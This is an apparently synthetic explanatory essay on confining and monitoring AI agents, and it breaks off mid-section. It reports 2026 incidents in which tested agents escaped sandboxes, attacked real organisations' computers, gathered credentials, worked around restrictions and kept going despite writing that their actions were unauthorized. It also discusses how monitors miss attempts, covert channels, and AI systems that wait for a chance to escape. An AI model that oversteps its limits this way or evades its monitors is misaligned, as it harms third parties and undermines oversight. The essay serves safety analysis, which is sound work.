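# Watching a confined AI: whether escape attempts can be detected, and how oversight works in practice

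## What it means to confine an AI system and to watch it

Confining an AI system means running it so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators chose. Operators usually monitor the system too, using people, software or other AI models to review what it does and raise an alert when something needs a decision. Computer security has used both ideas for decades. They became a practical matter for AI companies once language models began to run commands and browse websites, and an urgent one in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computers. It is still an open question whether anyone can watch such a system closely enough to notice an escape attempt and stop it in time.

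### Agents and sandboxes

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model writes some reasoning, issues a command, receives the result and continues, and nobody has to be present. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 that involved such runs. It says the models did roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, alternating between reasoning and tool use with no human turn in between.

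During training and testing, the agent's commands normally run in a sandbox, meaning a restricted computing environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's commands, for example when it edits a presentation. The model itself usually runs elsewhere, on the developer's servers, and exchanges messages with the sandbox. The sandbox therefore confines the effects of the commands. In this sense, an agent can escape without copying itself anywhere, by sending one command that reaches a forbidden machine.

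A sandbox can limit which files an agent sees, which programs it can run, which networks it can reach and whether it can contact people or other agents. The network limit tends to matter most. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills to block internet access by default, except for a connection to the model. The testers must verify this setup before every evaluation. Such strict isolation is hard to maintain when agents do real work. OpenAI's agents needed to install software packages, so the company let its sandboxes reach an internal service that supplied them. Each such exception adds another channel for overseers to understand.

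One reason to confine AI agents is that they make mistakes, which do little harm inside a disposable virtual computer. Testing is a stronger reason. To learn what a model could do in the wrong hands, companies set it exercises such as "capture the flag", in which it must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. For these exercises they reduce or remove the safeguards that block hacking in the public product, since otherwise the test would measure the safeguards. The sandbox then becomes the main protection. Anthropic ran the exercises behind its July disclosure on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic but not other people's systems, and the company later conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

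The exercises also reward persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, which are the traits that make a model more likely to test the limits of its sandbox, and testers repeat them thousands of times. Reinforcement learning has much the same effect. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well, including finding the answers online. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools became more common during one training run, and that the training went on to reinforce them.

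### From Lampson's note to the AI box

Lampson (1973) named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly, which leaves wrong output as evidence. It can also pass the data to the program's owner, and then "there will generally be no indication" that this has happened.

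One rule would be sufficient to prevent this: a confined program may call no other program at all. Lampson rejected total isolation as impractical, because even the routine services of an operating system can carry information out, and the rule would forbid those too. His alternative was to trust the operating system, confine every untrusted program that the service calls, and make the operating system close the leaks. He sorted the leaks into three groups:

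- storage that the service can write and an outsider can read, at once or later
- legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, whose figures can encode a message
- covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the load that the program puts on the machine

His remedy for bills and covert channels was "masking", in which the customer determines what goes into the channel and the operating system enforces it, if necessary by slowing the program down. Because this can be inefficient, a customer willing to tolerate some leakage can instead accept a cap on how much information gets through.

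Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This is as much a problem for watching as for blocking, because nobody monitors a channel they have not thought of. Lampson was more hopeful about catching a program that tries to break out, because the attempt itself may expose it.

In the 2000s, writers on the future of AI applied the idea of confinement to systems that did not yet exist. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, defines "AI boxing" as isolating a powerful AI so that it cannot interact with the world, apart from limited communication with a human liaison. According to the entry, the keepers must prevent the AI both from acting on the world and from persuading them to let it out. Lampson did not need to consider persuasion, because the programs of 1973 were not capable of it. The entry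 says a box is unlikely to hold in the long term but may add some safety. The next section examines the case for and against that judgement.

Most confined agents today have nobody to persuade, unlike in the picture of one system talking with one keeper, and much of the time nobody is watching them. Fortune (2026) describes an evaluation run as a single test session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment and its actions are logged for review. Anthropic's first search for incidents in July 2026 covered 141,006 such runs.

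### Escapes in pursuit of a task

An escape attempt, as the term is used here, is any action by a confined system to reach something outside its permitted channels, whatever its motive. In most public cases, the agent was still trying to finish its assignment. The word "escape" suggests a prisoner who wants to be free, and press coverage has encouraged that image, with *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) a typical example.

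Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the assigned task. The models had been told to capture a flag, and they kept trying to do so on real systems that belonged to strangers. Anthropic attributed this to recklessness, combined with a tendency to explain away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists milder cases of the same kind, including its model Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee.

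In OpenAI's account, cheating on a test was also a primary driver, as agents looked for solutions to their exercises. But OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather access and credentials that might be useful to a group of agents. Other agents saw what the group was doing and declined to join. Most publicly reported cases therefore involve agents going too far to complete an assigned task, but some exceptions deserve to be taken seriously.

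The agents also overstepped different kinds of limits. OpenAI's agents got out of sandboxes that were meant to be isolated from the internet. In Anthropic's four incidents, a misconfiguration had left internet access open, although the instructions told the model it had none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic reserves the term "sandbox escape" for cases where a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, which would exclude the cases where internet access was open. The wider definition includes them, provided that what is "permitted" depends on the instructions as well as the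 sandbox's technical limits.

Bad connections are much easier to detect when a sandbox should have no internet access, because any connection is then a warning. When the internet is open, the agent makes many legitimate connections, and a monitor can pick out the bad one only by knowing the assignment. Hacking exercises make this harder, because the agent is supposed to break into machines, and a wrongful break-in differs from an assigned one only in its target. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did not specify which targets were in bounds. Anthropic now asks testers to specify them in every prompt and to give the monitor the same information.

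Motive also affects how much the public cases can prove. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in those incidents. Such an agent is easier for a monitor to catch than one that hides what it did.

### What a watcher can see

A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews what a system does and can raise an alert. Anthropic asks testers to run monitors over a model's "thinking, actions, and network activity", which are three different kinds of evidence.

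Actions are the commands an agent issues, the files it changes and the pages it requests. They are the most direct evidence, but their meaning depends on context. During an exercise, one of Anthropic's models attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Someone reading only the commands could easily have mistaken the attack for part of the exercise.

Network traffic is the data that passes between the sandbox and other machines. Equipment outside the sandbox can record it, so the record doesn't have to depend on anything the model writes. The record shows that a connection took place and often where it led, but gives much less information about why. It is also weak evidence of misuse when the model uses an approved connection, which is Lampson's problem of the legitimate channel. For example, OpenAI's agents misused the package service that their sandboxes had permission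 to reach.

The third kind of evidence, which did not exist in Lampson's day, is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they act or answer. It can reveal a plan before the first command, and it can show doubts that the action log would never contain. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. The text may also be incomplete or wrong, and Anthropic warns that models do not always put everything into words. When Anthropic later tried one set of reasoning-based monitors on its own incidents, they missed the most worrying one. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and detected no real harm.

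An agent's transcript is the stored record of its messages, reasoning text and tool use. A monitor can read it while the agent works or long afterwards. Reading it afterwards allows time for thought and for a second pass with better tools, but if a break-in has already happened, the developer can only tell the victim and try to prevent the next one. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest incident in its July disclosure dated from April, and the company began its review on 23 July.

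Live monitoring does not stop anything either unless it is connected to a mechanism that can block the agent's actions. A monitor may only send an alert, and the person who receives it may be asleep. Conversely, a network block can stop an attempt that nobody notices, which leaves the agent free to try something else. After the incidents, Anthropic built a live monitor for its evaluations. When it flags an attempt to break out, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

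### Four steps from attempt to interruption

For watching to stop an escape, four things have to happen:

1. The attempt leaves a visible sign, somewhere that a monitor can look.
2. The monitor recognises the sign for what it is.
3. Someone decides to act, or has decided beforehand what the software should do.
4. The action takes effect before the agent gets out or does harm.

Each step can fail while the others work. Lampson's silent leak makes the first step fail, and the monitor that accepted the talk of a simulation failed at the second. The decision to act is easy to overlook because it depends more on an organisation than on technology. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access in late May 2026, well before the July break-in, and that these signs should have triggered an earlier response. Software can make the decision instead, but its mistakes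 can halt harmless runs. An alert that is prompt by office standards may also be late for an agent that works through the night.

An attempt is stopped only if every step succeeds, so the chances of the steps multiply. Let p₁ be the chance that an attempt leaves a visible sign, p₂ the chance that the monitor recognises a visible sign, and so on, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of stopping the attempt is then p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. Suppose, for illustration, that every step works 99% of the time. The chance of stopping a single attempt is then about 96%, but the chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts is only about 2%.

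Real escape attempts are not independent, because a gap in the monitoring that lets one agent through will probably let the next one through too. But one detection can protect many later runs if the operators respond broadly enough. Anthropic, for example, halted all its hacking evaluations on the day its review found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The following sections examine how well the four steps hold up outside an invented calculation, starting with the argument that a system watched closely enough could not escape at all.

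## The argument that a closely watched system cannot escape

The optimistic view of confinement rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The system runs on hardware that its operators own.
2. Because everything it does takes place on that hardware, the operators can record all of it.
3. An escape takes several steps, and each step gives the operators a chance to notice.
4. One alarm is enough, because the operators can then switch the system off.

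If all four hold, a system would have to complete a series of visible actions without setting off an alarm, which sounds close to impossible. Most early writers on confining advanced AI rejected that conclusion. They were thinking about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an AI "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Some of their objections still apply rather well to the agents of 2026, though others are weaker for those agents.

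### Owning the hardware

A computer's owners can unplug it, pause it or cut its network cable. They have much less control over the effects of its output once other people and machines receive it.

The computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their own homes, with limited data access to the outside world and masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Over a period of years, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

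The philosopher David Chalmers later described the keepers' ideal as a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI systems begin to design ever more capable successors. In his scheme, developers would create such systems inside a simulated world, watch how they behave there, and only then decide whether to give them access to the real one. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof version is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system that nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets out information that affects the observer.

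Chalmers wanted to stop information leaking in as well, because a very capable system that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade its keepers to release it. Developers break this rule when they train today's language models on enormous quantities of human writing.

One way to limit an AI's influence on the outside world is to let it do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed such an "Oracle AI" in *Thinking inside the box* and found that even this presents considerable challenges. In a related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warned that, among other dangers, people could fall into traps, give in to manipulation or become dependent on the oracle. He still judged confined oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", and noted that keepers could add many further precautions.

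Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a stricter protocol. The keepers would ask only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help, given enough time. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks the AI which to try first. A bad answer wastes three years but does no other damage, and the reply fits into a single bit. The reason for such short replies, according to slides on containment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that a few bits of output leave no room for hidden messages or tricks.

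Few valuable questions have this form, however, and even twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million messages. The keepers would also be constantly tempted to ask for a little more detail. An agent that runs commands for twenty hours is at the opposite extreme from such an oracle, because it is useful for the actions it takes. Anthropic's four incidents show that ownership may then offer little protection, since the models attacked computers belonging to strangers.

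### Recording everything

Operators can log every command an agent issues and all the data that leaves its sandbox, so the second premise is the easiest to defend, as long as it covers only the channels somebody thought to log. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of a processor's cooling fan, which few people would think of as an output but which could carry a coded signal if the AI controlled it. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

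A more common difficulty is that a complete record may be unintelligible. Operators could store every number that a neural network computes and still be unable to find a plan in them. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, therefore placed his hope in systems whose reasoning people can read. "Treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for the moment when a seemingly cooperative system begins to work against its operators. Turchin credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with noticing that such a turn should include a brief window of vulnerability, which Turchin concedes might last only a millisecond. A system cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so that decision should be visible. If the reasoning is continuously sent to a secure place that the system cannot alter, a separate program can search it for the decision and stop the system.

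In 2021 Turchin added that the machine-learning systems of the time had no readable stream of thought. Many current models write out a chain of thought, so one of the conditions he said were missing is now partly met. But the argument also requires the decision to appear as a distinct, readable step. Turchin admits that a system can work effectively against human interests without a plan that a person could read, much as a chess program can win by searching through possible moves.

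An AI may also cause harm without ever deciding to betray its operators. In one of his examples, a household robot is told to remove all round objects from a room and cuts off its owner's head. The robot followed its instructions as it interpreted them, so a monitor looking for betrayal would find nothing. Most of the 2026 incidents were closer to this than to a treacherous turn. To detect such cases, a monitor has to check whether the action was within what the operators permitted, whatever the agent's motive.

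### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no test can always determine in advance whether running a system's program will hurt anyone, even if the operators have a perfect record and the complete program.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A perfect test for harm would amount to exactly such a procedure:

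1. Assume that a perfect test exists, and call it Harm(R, D). For any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which first runs T on I and, once T has finished, carries out an action that harms humans.
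4. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
5. Apply the test to HaltHarm. It answers "true" exactly when T halts on I.
6. The test therefore solves the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing showed to be impossible. So the test cannot exist.

Suppose T checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. To decide whether this HaltHarm is dangerous, the perfect test would have to settle the conjecture, and for other choices of T it would have to settle many other mathematical questions.

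Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. It follows that no single algorithm can solve every instance of what they call the containment problem.

The paper's title overstates the theorem. The paper defines a machine as "containable" if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Blocking every program prevents the harm but does not meet this definition, because harmless programs cannot act either. The theorem does not rule out plain restrictions that need no prediction, although they make the system less useful. For example, if a computer has no outgoing connection, no program on it can send data over a network, whether or not the program halts. One-way network hardware works on this principle.

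The argument also does not rule out monitors that work while a program is running. The hypothetical test has to produce its result before the program runs, but a monitor can let T run indefinitely and interrupt HaltHarm if the harmful action begins, without having to work out in advance whether T halts. This works only if the monitor can recognise the harmful action as it begins, and whether an action harms humans may depend on consequences that nobody can yet see.

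Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept approximate tests. They write that, in the best case, people would have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, did not make this concession. Its abstract called containment impossible, while the 2021 abstract calls "total containment" impossible.

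Ordinary software is subject to the same limit. Rice's theorem, a more general result, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people nevertheless run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, though it is a judgement about future systems and isn't part of the proof.

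The paper does contain one useful warning for people who build monitors. It discusses a related problem about very small programs, which is unsolvable in general but may be solvable for programs of any given size. However, the method has to become more complex without limit as the programs grow. By analogy, a monitor that is good enough for one generation of AI systems may be too simple for the next.

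How much the theorem matters depends on what operators demand. The slides from MIRI distinguish three degrees of containment. With light containment, developers use containment software as long as it doesn't get in their way. With medium containment, they accept large but reasonable burdens while they test a system. Heavy containment is for situations that require a provable guarantee, and the theorem is a problem only for this degree.

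### Several steps, several chances

Bostrom proposed "tripwires", triggers that automatically shut an AI down if it becomes too dangerous. They are attractive partly because people are bad at watching for rare events. Turchin suggests several things that might set one off, including sudden growth in memory use and attempts by the system to read or change its own code. He also suggests decoys, tempting opportunities that the operators plant to see whether the system takes them. He expects decoys to work only on systems of limited intelligence, because a more advanced one would predict the trap.

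In his scheme, tripwires are one of several layers. He modelled the scheme on nuclear power plants, where engineers assume any single safeguard may fail.

| Level of defence | In a nuclear plant | In the scheme for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Physical properties of the reactor limit the chain reaction | Goals and architecture make failures less harmful |
| Active monitoring | Detectors trigger emergency rods that absorb neutrons | Circuit breakers stop a system that tries to improve itself or turns on its operators |
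| Barriers | A concrete building surrounds the reactor | Isolation keeps the system away from the internet and the outside world |
| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets protect the population | Last-resort tools try to stop a system that has already got out |

Turchin expects the most from the inner levels and thinks that developers who need the box have probably already failed. He gives the box about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI at that point.

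Layering safeguards is appealing because, if they fail independently, their chances of failure multiply. Four layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10,000 times. Even very poor safeguards become useful in large numbers. Turchin calculates that if thirty independent measures each fail 90% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is only about 4%.

This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Turchin reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, that a sufficiently capable agent may get through every layer for the same reason it got through the first, or may find a route that bypasses them all. If there is a 1% chance that the system has some ability that defeats all four layers at once, the overall risk is about 1%, a hundred times the calculated figure. A fifth layer with the same weakness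 would hardly change it.

The nuclear comparison also shows that safeguards can cause accidents. According to Turchin, the emergency rods at Chernobyl briefly increased the reaction they were supposed to stop, and the disaster happened while the operators were simulating an accident. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) saw a similar danger in testing AI. Developers will want to test a powerful system before using it, but a system with human-level intelligence might tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or manipulate the developers. Testing therefore needs strong confinement too, although people often know least about the system at that stage.

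An escape may not take several steps. That premise is most plausible if escaping means copying the program to another computer. Turchin proposes making the AI's program so large that a copy could not leave unnoticed. That would not help detect an agent that escapes by sending a single command, which gives the monitor only one chance to catch it.

### What happens after an alarm

The last premise, that one alarm is enough, depends on what the operators do when they get one. Suppose that an escape attempt leaves a visible sign with probability 0.99, that the monitor recognises a visible sign with probability 0.95, and that the operators act on a recognised sign in time with probability 0.90. The chance of stopping a single attempt is

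0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.846,

or about 85%. Suppose also that every attempt they do not stop gets through. If the system makes ten independent attempts, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.846¹⁰, or about 19%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 81%.

This calculation assumes that the operators let the system continue after every catch. If the first catch ends the run for good, a system that is caught cannot try again. With the same monitor and operators, the risk then falls from 81% to about 15%, the chance that the first attempt succeeds.

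Real organisations are somewhere in between. Let *s* be the chance that a catch ends the run for good. The chance of an escape within ten attempts is then

0.154 × (1 − *r*¹⁰) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = 0.846 × (1 − *s*).

| Share of catches that end the run for good | Chance of an escape within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One in ten | 60% |
| Half | 27% |
| Nine in ten | 17% |
| All | 15% |

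If the operators improve the monitor so that it recognises 99% of visible signs instead of 95%, but still restart the system after every catch, the risk of escape over ten attempts falls only from 81% to about 71%. Keeping the old monitor and ending the run after one catch in ten would reduce the risk more.

False alarms are the main reason not to end every flagged run. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless runs, then 100,000 harmless runs produce 1,000 false alarms. If there are also ten real attempts, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Operators who shut everything down at each alarm will lose a lot of work unnecessarily. They may start to dismiss alarms or take longer to check them, and then the 0.90 in the example no longer holds. As a result, operators can stop fewer attempts even when the monitor flags more of them.

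The operators also have to decide what ending a run "for good" means, because a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and stopping one leaves the others running. If ten copies each make one attempt at the same moment, catching one comes too late to prevent the other nine, and the risk is back at 81%. A new copy will also probably behave like the one that was stopped. To get the full benefit of a catch, the operators have to pause every copy until they understand what happened.

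Turchin wanted every trigger to stop the AI until its owners chose to restart it. He also wanted them to use a very powerful system as rarely as possible. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand uses leave about a 90% chance of no disaster. AI companies have not rationed their models this way. At the same rate, the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search would produce about fourteen failures on average.

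A model is easiest to switch off when it runs on the developer's own servers. Turchin points out that cloud computing makes this harder, because a customer cannot turn off Amazon's cloud, although Amazon can. Switching off the model also doesn't recall a command that has already reached someone else's computer.

### A system that waits

The worked example treats escape attempts as random. A capable system might instead behave well until it expected to succeed, and then make one attempt under the best conditions it could find. The operators would have no failed attempts to warn them, and their monitor's success against clumsy attempts would be a poor guide to its chances against this one. A clean record would be only weak evidence that the system was safe, because a system waiting for its chance would produce the same record as a harmless one. Tests in a simulated world have the same problem.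 Turchin thinks an advanced AI would probably recognise the simulation, although the operators might notice this in its readable reasoning.

The usual reply is that weaker systems would show the tendency first. To wait successfully, a system has to judge its own chances, hide its intentions and avoid every decoy, and less capable systems with the same inclination would get some of this wrong. Turchin describes a "Young AI", which has begun to seek more power but has not yet gained much. It must make risky decisions with poor information, limited time and limited computing power. Improving itself in secret would be especially hard, because the most effective methods would visibly change its pattern of computation. Chalmers was also more hopeful about confining early systems than later ones.

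The record of 2026 gives this reply some support. Agents overstepped their limits while they were still writing down their doubts, and Claude did not hide what it had done. But recklessness in pursuit of a task is a different tendency from patience, and seeing one is little evidence of how common the other is. The reply also assumes that progress is gradual enough for a weaker system to show warning signs first. Turchin allows for a fast failure in which a confined AI gains abilities very quickly, without new hardware or changes to its code. Early signs also help only if developers treat them as evidence about the next model. If developers just train the current model until its monitor stops raising alarms, the tendency may remain after the signs are gone.

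Another way to deter a patient system would be to make it unsure whether it has escaped. Turchin suggests nesting several simulations, each more realistic than the last. A system that broke out of one could not know whether it had reached the real world or another test, and might keep behaving well in case its operators were still watching. He recognises that this may fail for a system that sees nothing wrong in what it is doing. In Anthropic's incidents, models explained away signs that their targets were real. This suggests a worse problem, that doubt about whether the world is real can remove a reason for restraint for an agent intent on finishing an exercise.

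Even the pessimists think confinement is temporarily useful. Yampolskiy hopes it will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Turchin guesses that his layers of confinement could hold a system about as capable as ten people working together, and that one equal to more than a thousand would break most of them. He admits the lower figure is an intuitive bet. He also worries that a good box would lead its owners to run more dangerous experiments, and compares this to motorcyclists riding faster because they wear helmets.

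## Receive-only links: what engineering practice shows

A network restriction written in software works only if somebody sets it correctly and nobody changes it afterwards. Operators of power stations and military networks faced this problem long before AI companies did, and some of them installed hardware that carries data in only one direction. The equivalent for AI is a receive-only link, a network connection that lets data into a system but not out, so nobody has to watch it for escapes. However, the system needs more than incoming data to be useful, and meeting those other needs safely is difficult.

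### How a one-way link works

Two computers that communicate over optical fibre normally each have a transmitter, which turns data into pulses of light, and a receiver, which turns the pulses back into data. In a one-way link, the sending computer has only a transmitter and the receiving computer has only a receiver. Even a program with full control of the receiving computer cannot reply over the link, because its end has no transmitter and the other end has no receiver.

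Engineers call the device a data diode, after the electronic component that lets current through in only one direction. *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "unidirectional gateway" as another name.

A firewall can apply a similar policy by checking traffic against a list of rules. An administrator can write a rule wrongly, or relax it for a good reason and forget to restore it, and an intruder who takes over the firewall can rewrite the list. A data diode has no such list, and *Building a Resilient World*, an article from the International Society of Automation, points out that nobody can reprogram one to let data flow both ways. Coleman, a vice president at the security company Owl Cyber Defense, argues that software-only protections "can be bypassed or misconfigured". His company sells data diodes, so he has an interest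 in the comparison, but the misconfiguration behind the four Claude incidents supports him. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one partner had built all the evaluations involved.

The guarantee covers only the link, not the whole installation. If a technician plugs in a second cable, or the confined computer can reach another machine that has its own connection, data can leave by that route despite the diode. Air-gapped machines, which have no network connection at all, have the same weakness, and attackers have compromised them through people and portable media.

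A diode blocks attempts to send data out but doesn't record them, so operators won't know the system tried unless separate equipment logs the attempt. A one-way link therefore improves confinement but not detection. Coleman writes that US agencies recommend these links alongside monitoring and incident response.

### The price of having no reply

On an ordinary network connection, the receiving computer acknowledges each piece of data, and the sender retransmits any that go missing. Over a one-way link, the sender gets no acknowledgements, so it cannot detect whether the data arrived or whether the receiver was even switched on. It also cannot detect when the receiver is falling behind, so it has to send at a rate the receiver can reliably handle.

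Many common methods of transferring files and web pages cannot start without a reply from the receiver, so engineers place a helper computer on each side of the diode. The one on the sending side accepts the data and supplies the expected replies itself, then passes the data across. The one on the receiving side reassembles it.

Since the receiver cannot ask for a missing piece, the sender has to include spare data in advance. Suppose that operators send a copy of a billion web pages, each as a single block, and that the link loses one block in 10,000 at random. The receiver ends up without about 100,000 pages. There are two simple remedies:

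- The operators can send everything twice. A page is then missing only if both copies fail, which happens to about 10 pages, but the traffic doubles.
- They can add one check block to every ten pages, calculated so that the receiver can rebuild any single missing block in the group. About 100 pages are still missing, for only 10% more traffic.

In practice, losses tend to come in bursts. If the receiver is down for an hour, it may miss a page, its duplicate and the check block together, so a careful operator sends them at widely spaced times. Volume is also a constraint, since a 400-terabyte copy takes almost four days to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and more than a week if sent twice.

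Some designs allow a little return traffic. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed the Network Pump, which lets a limited flow of acknowledgements travel back. This allows more kinds of network software to work, but the acknowledgements are data moving in the forbidden direction, so they make a covert channel in Lampson's sense possible again.

These drawbacks are tolerable for a library of web pages, where a few gaps do little harm. They are much worse for an agent that needs one particular file, because the gap becomes apparent inside the enclosure and the system cannot request the file over the link.

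### Power stations send out, a confined AI takes in

A nuclear plant mostly needs protection from outside commands. Its operators are happy for head office to receive temperature and pressure readings, as long as neither head office nor anyone who has broken into its network can send instructions to the reactor's controls. The diode is therefore installed so that data can only flow out of the plant.

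In the United States, the federal rule 10 CFR 73.54 requires nuclear plant operators to provide high assurance that they have adequately protected their digital systems against cyber attack. It does not require a data diode. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to comply, in which operators sort systems into security levels and let data flow only outwards from the most protected levels. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose guidance is advisory, has recommended that systems at the most critical level send data out but receive nothing back, not even an acknowledgement.

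Other industries also use one-way links that run in this direction. The training company Fortiphyd's glossary entry *Data diode* gives the example of sending plant data to a corporate network. It warns that the device is not always practical where people need remote access. An engineer at home can see that a pump is overheating but cannot turn it off. The main US guidance for such sites is NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023). "Operational technology" means the computers that control physical equipment. According to Coleman, the guide treats one-way gateways as one part of a layered defence for high-risk environments.

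The proposal for AI reverses the flow, because the danger is what the system might do to the outside world. Its closest precedent is the military use of one-way links to keep secrets in, where data moves only from a less secret network to a more secret one. Analysts on the secret side can read outside reports, but nothing they write can leak back.

Experience with nuclear plants shows that the hardware works, but not that a receive-only AI would be safe. A plant that only sends data out is protected from bad input, but an AI that only receives data is not, because a diode does not inspect what it carries. Web pages can contain false information or text written to manipulate AI systems, and a confined system would read them like any other page. This design does not meet Chalmers's demand that information should not leak in either.

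### The channel that remains

A system that can only receive data is useful only if its operators have some way to get answers out. They might read the answers on a screen or carry approved files to another computer. They could also install a second diode pointing outwards, with a reviewer checking data before it passes through. Together, the two diodes form a two-way connection, although the operators can inspect each direction separately.

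This arrangement helps a monitor considerably, because everything that leaves has to pass a single point, at a speed the operators choose.

The remaining channel can still carry a lot of information if the answers are long reports rather than Yampolskiy's single bits. Software is riskier, because anyone who runs the system's program on a connected computer gives the system a delayed way to act outside. The reviewer has to understand the program well enough to predict what it will do, which is the problem discussed in the last section.

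Receive-only links suit today's agents poorly, because the model usually runs outside the sandbox and the connection between them must carry commands in and results out. Even in its rules for offline hacking tests, Anthropic allows this one connection and asks testers to keep its access keys outside the sandbox. A receive-only link could not simply have replaced the faulty setting in the tests that went wrong.

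The alternative is to put the model and its sandbox inside the same enclosure. A developer could do this on its own premises but would have to dedicate expensive hardware to it. An outside tester would need the developer to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic counts the theft of weights among its usual security risks, so using the strictest confinement for an outside test would create another opportunity for theft.

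### Offline copies, caches and live access

Operators can let an agent read the web without giving it an open connection. They can load a full copy inside the enclosure or run a cache, a shared service that stores copies of pages and supplies them on request. Some caches return nothing when they have no copy of a page, while others fetch it from the live site.

| | Full offline copy | Cache, stored pages only | Cache with live fetching | Live access |
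|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far a request travels | Stays inside the enclosure | Stops at the cache | Reaches the website if the cache has no copy | Reaches the website |
| Age of the pages | As old as the last delivery | As old as the stored copy | Current when newly fetched | Current |
| Can the agent change a real site? | No | No, if the cache is secure | Possibly, depending on what the cache forwards | Yes |
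| Does it work over a receive-only link? | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the full copy is compatible with a receive-only link, because every other option requires the agent to send requests, which are outgoing messages. With live access, a request goes to a stranger's computer, which may act on it. With a cache of stored pages, a request goes only to a machine that the operators own, but that machine becomes a target because it has more connections than the sandbox.

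Someone also has to decide what goes into a full copy before the agent starts work. If the agent later needs another page, a person has to fetch it. This is slow, but it gives the operators a short list of requests they can read.

Services called "caches" vary widely in risk. Before its July 2026 incident, OpenAI let some research jobs reach the web through a cache with centrally enforced controls. According to the company's technical report on the incident, agents in one job in May used this cache to create and write to a repository on an outside website. Because the cache could send changes out as well as bring pages in, it was much closer to live access for confinement than its name suggests.

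### The restrictions of August and October 2026

OpenAI's August 2026 rule is stricter. It bars high-risk or untrusted jobs from reaching the internet, either directly or through another machine. They may use only a cached service, and only for specific work that needs it. Other research jobs may also use the service, including to fetch live pages, with OpenAI's approval in each case.

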